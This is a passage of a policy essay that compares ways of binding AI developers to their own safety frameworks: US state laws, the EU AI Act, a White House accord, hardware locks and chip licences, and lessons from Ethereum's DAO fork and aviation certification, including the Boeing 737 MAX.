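This should make it much harder to ignore a rule. In the testing example, an auditor would ask for the contract with the outside testers and see that they had two weeks instead of four. But the audit only checks whether the company followed its framework, so if the framework had promised just "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have little to measure the company against. A yearly report may also arrive long after customers have started using the model.

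### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue.

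Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests designed to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are broad, and a company could argue for a long time about what counts as adequate mitigation, but it cannot settle the question by editing its own policy. If it deletes a safeguard that it needs to control a systemic risk, it breaks the Act even though it complies with its new framework.

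The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which it must otherwise show by other means.

Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. They decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if it meets that standard. They can revise the framework, but must log what changed and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. They also send the office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The deadlines for incident reports range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15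 days, for some other serious harms. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this definition much better than the American ones.

Each signatory still defines acceptable risk for itself, but an official can contest that definition, which is not the case under the American laws. A developer that lowered its standard would have to persuade the AI Office that the new version was still state of the art. If it withdrew from the Code, it would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

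The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that defies a demand to withdraw a model.

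The Act also has an unusual provision for cases where the Commission is considering action over a systemic risk. If the developer offers to take certain measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer would have chosen the wording, as it does in its own framework, but could no longer change it alone.

### What a fine costs a large developer

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in the equivalent of the maximum first fine about every eight minutes.

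New York's RAISE Act originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but an amendment lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment reduced the largest fine from about four hours of Anthropic's revenue to about 24 minutes.

The table compares these sums with what EU action could cost Anthropic. The estimates assume that Anthropic keeps earning at its third-quarter rate for a full year. The estimate for the withdrawal also uses invented proportions, with European customers providing a fifth of revenue and the withdrawn model accounting for half of their spending.

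| Sanction | Cost | Equivalent in Anthropic's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A year of New York's daily fine for not filing a statement | $365,000 | 3 minutes |
| Maximum first fine in one state | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum later fine in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| Withdrawal of one model from the EU for 90 days | $1.6 billion | 9 days |
| Maximum EU fine | $2 billion | 11 days |

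The European fine is about two thousand times the American one. It may be much smaller than the table suggests for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. If revenue had grown fivefold since then, the maximum would be about $400 million, or a little over two days of current revenue.

Unlike a fine, a withdrawal costs the company more each day until it fixes the problem. On the assumptions above, the model's absence from Europe costs $18 million a day, and the total exceeds even the $2 billion fine after about 110 days. Customers may also switch to a rival and stay there. An executive can treat a fine as the price of launching early, but no payment lets the company lawfully keep selling a withdrawn model. The three state laws give the attorney general no comparable power, although he might seek an injunction under other state law.

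The American figures could change depending on how courts count violations. SB 53 allows fines of $1 million "per violation" but does not specify whether a company that sells an inadequately tested model for 90 days has committed one violation or 90. Ninety violations would cost $90 million in California, about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. In New York, with one fine at the lower rate and 89 at the higher, the total would be $268 million, or about a day and a half of revenue.

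A lawsuit can harm a company beyond the fine. The attorney general could obtain internal messages, executives might have to testify, and business customers would learn that the company had broken its safety rules. For a company that markets itself as careful, this harm could easily outweigh a $1 million fine. But it depends on someone bringing the case, and no private citizen can sue for the penalty if the attorney general decides not to.

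A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of $100,000, which is less than a minute of Anthropic's revenue. The company would not delay an important launch to avoid that. The state laws will mostly influence developers that want to be seen to obey the law or that fear bad publicity.

### Whether the regulated company should write the rule

The main argument for this technique is that the science changes faster than legislation. Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026. If a legislature had written the earlier definition into law, the company would have had to follow it until the law was amended, even if everyone agreed it was flawed. Developers also know more than legislators about which tests reveal a danger, and a company that invents a better test can adopt it immediately.

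The states did write one technical number into their laws, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that defines a frontier model, and it may become outdated. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computation and fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

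The technique also lets a state start with something companies already accept. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. SB 53 requires those developers to publish as well, and it adds little burden for a developer that already follows its framework.

The objection to these laws is that a company will write rules it expects to find convenient. A legal penalty can make this worse, because the company with the most precise promises has the most ways to break the law. If one developer promises four weeks of outside testing and another promises testing "as appropriate", and both stop after two weeks, only the first is liable. Its lawyers will probably advise it to copy the second developer's wording. They may also recommend a clause that relaxes safeguards when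 a competitor is careless, since a company that uses the clause is still following its framework.

Publicity, by contrast, encourages companies to be specific, because customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks and embarrass a company whose framework is vague. Judging by the low scores that Lily Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks in 2025, this pressure has not been enough so far. The scores show how much room the laws leave for weak frameworks, but they date from before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot be used to judge whether legal liability has made frameworks vaguer.

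Braithwaite's missing step, agency approval, would meet the objection because an agency could reject a framework that promised only "appropriate" tests. The agency would need staff who understood the models well enough to judge, and its reviews would slow down good changes along with bad ones. The EU goes part of the way by letting officials contest a framework after the company adopts it. New York's new office can write further rules on reporting and publication, which could at least make vague frameworks easier to spot, but the act does not let it approve or reject frameworks.

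### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

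The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Under the terms they agreed, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on directors is weaker, as each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

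These dates are much earlier than Illinois's, whose first audits are not due until 2028. The auditor's task under the accord is also broader in one respect, because it is supposed to include assessing whether the controls on the models work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its framework. If the accord's auditors do this thoroughly and publish their findings, outsiders could learn something useful well before the Illinois audits begin.

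But as Stan points out, no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It also writes its own "minimum" standards, so it could set them at whatever level it already meets.

Mascellino reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a signatory that has no auditor on 1 January has broken no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The administration could criticise the company in public or quietly favour its competitors for government work, but it has announced no penalty. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement on the day of the signing.

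State law might fill a small part of the gap. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, California's attorney general could sue the company for making a misleading statement about how it managed catastrophic risk. A company that admitted it had missed the deadline would not face that claim.

### Federal moves to displace the state laws

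A developer that dislikes a state law can ask Congress to override it, since federal law prevails over conflicting state law. SB 53 expressly yields to federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

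According to Wilson Sonsini, the administration had not challenged California's or New York's law by July 2026. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more exposed to a challenge because of its audits. The argument for a single federal standard is reasonable in itself, since three sets of deadlines and forms cost money and add little safety. The danger for safety is that Congress might remove the state duties and leave only the accord. The accord allows for its measures eventually becoming law, and such a law could bind developers more tightly than any state law now does if it carried a serious penalty. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that federal policy remains one of self-regulation for now.

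The state laws also contain their own exceptions. All three allow a developer to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois extends this to its whole act if the federal standard also requires equivalent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify, because it requires nothing. More troublingly, California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract required a developer to deliver a model too soon to complete the promised tests, the developer could argue that the contract had released it from its framework. The agency and the company could agree on such a term without California's approval.

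## Technical locks on operators

The three states' laws punish a company only after it breaks a rule. A technical lock builds the rule into the equipment so that the equipment blocks the prohibited act. A lock could also depend less on the company's goodwill. Sawaf argues that every AI governance framework now in operation needs the developer's cooperation. In March 2023, for example, an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of them did.

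Suppose the operator that promised four weeks of outside testing encrypts each new model's weights, and its servers can decrypt them only after the outside testers have signed a digital certificate. If the chief executive orders an early launch, the engineers cannot run the model. A fail-closed design like this blocks an action unless it has valid authorisation. Automatic shutdown systems in nuclear reactors follow a similar principle. Under many company procedures, by contrast, a launch goes ahead if the committee with the power to halt it does nothing.

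### Splitting a key among several people

Many employees of a leading developer can access its models' weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends "least privilege", which means giving people access only while they need it. Fewer people could then misuse the weights, but each of them could still do so alone or on an executive's order. Shared authorisation prevents any one of them from doing this by requiring approval from at least *k* of *n* keyholders.

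One way to do this is secret sharing, which divides a key into pieces that are useless separately. *Panther* (2025), a paper on private computing in the cloud, describes the simplest version, for two people. Suppose the key is 4,821. A computer picks a random number, 7,390, and gives it to one person. The other gets 7,431. The two numbers add up to 14,821, and the last four digits of that sum are the key. Neither person can work out the key alone, because each number is compatible with every possible key.

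For a 3-of-5 lock, the computer can draw a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and give each keyholder a different point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three keyholders can redraw it and read off the key. Two keyholders learn nothing about the key, since for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points.

Once three people have rebuilt the key, anyone who copies it can use it again without asking them. The keyholders therefore have to combine their pieces inside protected equipment that deletes the key after use. Alternatively, the key can stay in the equipment, which acts on each request only after verifying signatures from enough keyholders.

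Two-person approval is already a standard security control in the United States, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI. The draft describes how a developer could protect its models from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Critical operations on the most sensitive weights would need two people, at least one of them from the most strictly vetted group of staff. The weights would sit in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed software, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying them out quickly.

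The draft is mainly about spies and disloyal employees. The company decides which operations need two people and who those people are, so the rule would bind an engineer much more tightly than the chief executive. To bind the chief executive, people outside the company's control would have to hold some of the keys.

Several researchers have proposed the same kind of lock for large training runs. A run would start only after every required party, such as a group of governments, had signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this idea "speculative" and finds no prototype. Its proponents have not settled who would sign, how to manage the keys, or what happens if one party does not answer.

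### The arithmetic of a 3-of-5 lock

Suppose the chief executive wants to launch before the tests are finished and puts pressure on five keyholders. Each gives way with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The lock opens wrongly if at least three give way:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The total is about 5.8 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single keyholder. The protection weakens if the chief executive keeps trying. Over four launches, with fresh decisions each time, the chance that at least one goes out wrongly is about 21 percent.

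If all five keyholders answer to one executive and give way together, the lock opens wrongly 20 percent of the time, so the other four keyholders add no protection. The rate is the same if only three answer to that executive, because three keys are enough to open the lock. With two such keyholders and three independent ones, the rate is 10.4 percent. An operator that wants the protection of a 3-of-5 lock should therefore give its own staff no more than two keys, and preferably fewer.

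### Checking what a distant machine is running

An outside keyholder needs to know what software will run a model before approving its use. Remote attestation provides evidence of this without a visit to the data centre. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and altering even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, and the keyholder checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this evidence is only as reliable as the list and the manufacturer's system for certifying its chips.

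A report restricts the operator only if the keyholders release the decryption key solely to machines running approved software. In the testing example, the approved software would not run a model without the testers' certificate. If the operator's engineers deleted that check, the software's fingerprint would change and the keyholders would not release the key.

This technology is already on sale. It lets customers use a cloud company's computers while keeping their data hidden from that company (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that an outsider can verify that a chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper processor with its protected mode switched on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also prototyped tests that hide the model's weights from the tester and the questions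 from the developer.

Attesting to a whole training run is much harder. Ansari notes that the version on Nvidia's H100 does not cover work spread over several chips, while a frontier run may use thousands. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection.

Attestation is also weak against whoever physically holds the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for one such attack, because its security promise does not cover physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic. Physical access is a bigger problem for binding operators than for protecting cloud customers, because an operator with its own data centre owns the machines that are supposed to bind it. An operator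 that rents its chips is easier to bind, because another company controls the building.

### Licences and limits inside AI chips

A chip could also be designed to work only with permission. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that changes only the chip's built-in software. A regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of computing, and the chip deducts what the owner uses from that amount.

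*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into a chip's circuits. Each would control something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. The block generates a random number and sends it to the regulator, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its usage allowance. This allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls with each operation. When it runs out, the block stops working. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number for each one. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

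The design is fail-closed, so a chip stops when its licence expires unless it receives a new one with a valid signature, which the owner cannot forge. If the design relied on a stop signal instead, the owner could block it. If licences last a week and the regulator refuses to renew one after a breach, the chips stop within a week, even if the owner has disconnected them from the internet.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible device, a "guarantee processor" sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip and could enforce a limit on the computing used to train a model. The processors would need to keep a separate count for each chip to avoid counting the same operations twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result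 to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the reported total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that limits on individual chips would not restrain a large training run that a developer had divided into smaller ones.

The owner of such a chip could also commit it to a set of rules that the owner cannot revoke for a fixed period. Two rival developers could each commit their chips to the same training limit for six months, and each could verify the other's commitment. If they agreed to renew before the six months ended, a rival that planned to leave would give some warning by not renewing. That would ease the fear of falling behind that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

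None of these chips exists. The H100 does have counters that record its operations, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock with a licence, but Ansari finds no working prototype of a secure compute limit or an embedded off-switch. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

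| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Established control; draft standard for AI |
| Attestation of a single AI chip | On sale |
| Tests that keep both the model and the questions private | Prototype |
| Attestation of a whole frontier training run | Needs research |
| Licences and compute limits enforced by secure hardware | Designs on paper |
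| Approval of a training run by several governments | Proposal |

Congress has been considering a measure milder than a lock, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited country. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause stating that it does not require a kill switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could do this tracking, although its industry association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges location checks affordable but warns of significant shortcomings, and recommends that a trusted third party run them.

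### How Ethereum reversed a transfer its code had allowed

The best-known test of a rule written in code came in 2016 on Ethereum, a shared financial ledger that many independent computers maintain. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on this ledger. On 17 June, someone exploited a mistake in its code that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the program updated their balance. They took about $60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026).

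The code had permitted every withdrawal. Fortune's *Ethereum fall out* (2016) explains that nobody had the authority to return the money, and that the ledger was supposed to make transactions irreversible even when they exploited a mistake. But the stolen ether had gone into a subsidiary fund with a waiting period, which gave the community time to argue about what to do. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin told users that day that the attacker could not withdraw it yet (*CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, 2016).

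The Ethereum Foundation could not impose a solution. Wilcke (2016) wrote on its blog, in *To fork or not to fork*, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Developers offered new software with a one-off exception to the ledger's rules. On 20 July, this exception moved about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin (2016) wrote in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of the miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, adopted the change. A minority continued with the old ledger, on which the original transfer still stood.

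The people who ran the system switched to a version with different rules, without breaking the code's cryptography. This took 33 days of public debate and the agreement of most of the network, so no one person could have changed the rule alone. An AI company that runs all its own servers faces no such obstacle. It controls the equivalent of every miner, so its chief executive can order the new software in an afternoon.

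### Updates, keys and the choice of system

An operator that controls a lock's updates can remove the lock. *Technical Options* suggests that updates should also need signatures from *k* of *n* parties, with a larger majority for major changes. But an update can change who approves the next one. If three of five keyholders can approve any update, they can expel the other two or let a single person approve everything afterwards. Changes to the list of keyholders therefore need a higher threshold than ordinary repairs.

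Whoever holds the licensing keys has a similar power. Petrie recommends dividing them among several independent parties, because a thief who obtained them could issue unlimited licences. A lawful holder could abuse them too. A government that can switch off a company's chips over a safety breach could also do it to punish a political opponent. Ansari thinks many countries would refuse chips that a foreign power could disable.

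Even a perfect lock restricts only the equipment that contains it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that developers could train prohibited models on stockpiles of ordinary chips. Encrypting a model's weights also gives no protection if the operator has kept an unencrypted copy. A law would have to require the lock, and inspectors would have to look for machines without it.

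A lock that the operator can remove may still be useful. An executive who could otherwise waive a testing rule in a private conversation would need engineers to rewrite software or move the model to other machines. That work takes time and leaves records, and more people learn what is happening. Any of them might report it to the board or the attorney general.

### When the lock blocks a repair

A lock can also prevent something the company ought to do. Suppose a faulty update causes a model's classifiers to let through questions about biological weapons, and installing the repair needs the keyholders' approval. If each keyholder is unreachable with probability 0.1, the choice of *k* involves a trade-off:

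| Approvals needed out of five | Opens wrongly under pressure | Stays shut when a repair is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 | 5.8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 | 0.7 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 0.03 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful launches, but it leaves the company unable to install an urgent repair two times in five. Under the American guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, organisations should consider this risk where public safety may need an immediate response.

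Chips that need licences could fail on a larger scale. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so the regulator would need backups in several places. Licences that last several days would let work continue through a network failure, but they would also let an operator who broke the rules keep using the chips for those days. *Technical Options* also considers a minimum level of service that no authority could revoke, to protect owners from abuse. If that minimum had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

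The operator can reduce the danger by making it easier to stop a model than to start one. In the classifier example, any one keyholder could take the model offline immediately, but three would still have to approve putting the repaired version into service. This works well if customers can manage without the model for a few hours. A hospital that relies on it for urgent decisions may not be able to, and its patients could be harmed while the operator finds the keyholders. An emergency exception would shorten the wait, but an impatient executive could also use it when there is no emergency.

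## Aviation: safety management under a certificate

Airlines, like AI developers, write many of their own safety rules, assess their own risks and investigate their own mistakes. But an airline needs a government certificate to carry passengers, and the government can revoke it.

An airline finds and controls hazards through a safety management system (SMS). The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the standard for these systems in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The agency cannot punish an airline, so each member country must write the standard into its own law. The American version is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces.

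### Four components and an accountable executive

eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the government's online text of Part 5, lists four components. The safety policy states the company's goals, its commitment of resources and its rules for reporting hazards. Safety risk management means finding hazards, judging how severe and how likely the harm is, and designing controls. Safety assurance covers the monitoring, audits and investigations that show whether the controls work. Safety promotion is training and communication, including telling employees why a procedure has changed.

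The company must also name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operations under its certificate and controls the money and staff for them. This person signs the safety policy and reviews the company's safety performance. Other managers can do the daily work, but the accountable executive remains ultimately responsible. An airline therefore cannot shift the blame for a crash by giving the title to a safety manager who doesn't control the budget.

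The accountable executive is usually responsible for profits as well as safety, and so has a reason to accept risks. Part 5 requires the company to specify which levels of management may accept a risk, but it does not require anyone independent to agree.

Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards "without concern of reprisal". The company's policy must also define unacceptable behaviour and when it will lead to discipline. A mechanic who reports fitting the wrong part should not face reprisal for the report, but the company can still punish one who falsifies records.

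The FAA adopted its first rule on safety management systems in January 2015 and gave American airlines until March 2018 to put them in place. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies, and manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft or other product. Existing companies in these groups have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The 2024 rule also widened the definition of a hazard to include conditions that could cause an incident short of an accident (FAA, *Significant Changes to Part 5*). The NTSB (2024), which investigates accidents for the federal government, welcomed the extension but said more was needed to protect all passengers.

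### What the certificate adds

Under FAA guidance (2026), the company is responsible for developing and implementing its safety management system (SMS) and for managing its own risks. The FAA can ask for evidence that the system meets Part 5, and it approves a manufacturer's plan for introducing one, but the company designs the process for deciding which risks are acceptable. On its own, an SMS would resemble an AI developer's framework.

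The FAA binds the company through the certificates it requires. An airline needs an operating certificate. A manufacturer needs a type certificate for each design and a production certificate for its factory, and every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can suspend or revoke these. It can also ground a model entirely or issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect, repair or operate the model in a particular way. The company's executives cannot amend or waive any of these orders.

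In October 2019, the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop that had rebuilt a faulty sensor on an aircraft that later crashed. Xtra lost its right to do repairs because the FAA found that, for almost ten years, the shop had not kept the records required by the manual it had written. The FAA began investigating only after the crash, which shows the limits of inspection.

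### One hazard, from report to audit

Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft that each make five flights a day, or 182,500 flights a year. A mechanic fits a refurbished sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the paperwork, the repair shop tested the sensor, but its readings are off by several degrees. She replaces it and files a confidential report.

The safety staff search the maintenance records and find two similar cases in the last 100,000 flights. At that rate, the airline should expect between three and four a year. A wrong reading could set off false warnings just after take-off, so the staff rate the possible harm as severe and the risk as unacceptable.

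They propose that mechanics test every refurbished sensor on the aircraft before it flies. Under Part 5, before introducing this control, the staff must judge whether it would make the risk acceptable. If the test catches 95 percent of bad sensors, the airline should expect one to get through about every five and a half years. The airline must also warn others who could deal with the hazard, such as the repair shop.

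Six months later an auditor examines 50 sensor replacements and finds no record of a test for eight of them. The staff learn that mechanics on night shifts have no time for it, and they have to assess the risk again. Managers could have suppressed the hazard at any stage:

| Stage | How managers could suppress it | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Give worse shifts to mechanics who report problems | A complaint to the FAA |
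| Risk assessment | Assume that bad sensors are ten times rarer | The maintenance records |
| Decision | Accept the risk because testing would delay flights | The record of who accepted it |
| Control | Order the test but provide no time for it | An honest audit |
| Audit | Inspect only the bases that do the test | An FAA inspector who picks other bases |

The false assumption in the risk assessment would cut the predicted rate of bad sensors to about one every three years, which the company might consider tolerable. Part 5 requires an airline to produce its safety data only on request, so the mechanic's report would not automatically go to the FAA. But manufacturers that hold both a type and a production certificate must send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months.

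### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to some manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check designs against federal requirements on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes their unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing pays them, and they work beside the people whose designs they approve. Sawaf objects to AI companies governing themselves on the grounds that drivers cannot issue their own licences. That objection also applies here, though less strongly, because the FAA can withdraw the delegation.

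The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how delegation failed. Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

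The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. A new function might have led the FAA to examine the aircraft more closely and require more training. To avoid both, Boeing employees planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who was supposed to enforce the rules, agreed to this reinterpretation.

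MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty part could set it off. Boeing did not classify the software as critical to safety, and most pilots did not know it existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and the law did not require it to.

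In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not change the design adequately in response, and the representative did not pass the concerns to the FAA, which relied on such employees to report what Boeing's managers might prefer to leave out. When Boeing surveyed its representatives that year, 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

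The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted the sensor from Xtra Aerospace to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight it gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain recorded the warnings but not the use of the cut-out switches, so the crew that flew the aircraft the next day did not know what had saved it. On their flight MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

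The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Instead, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency's own analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

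The FAA's problem was partly cultural. The committee found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled its technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about delegation in February 2021, finding that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments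 of MCAS until after the first crash, though both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to an old design.

The MAX is poor evidence about mandatory safety management systems because Part 5 did not yet apply to manufacturers. Even without a mandatory system, Boeing's staff had identified the danger. A duty to send the FAA a summary of employee reports might have brought the representative's warning to the agency, provided they had trusted the reporting system enough to use it.

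### The cap on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing's workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the accident revealed widespread lapses in production. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls this limit unprecedented.

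The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month on 17 October 2025, according to the Lynnwood Times (2026), and to 47 in May 2026. AviationPros reported that before the second increase, Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate and FAA inspectors reviewed its assembly lines. Boeing has found the new rate hard to sustain, and in September Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that the company was not making wings fast enough. Boeing hopes to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

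Boeing needs a new assembly line at Everett, Washington, to increase 737 production further. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA has added the 737 to the site's production certificate. But Boeing must still pass the final stage of an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

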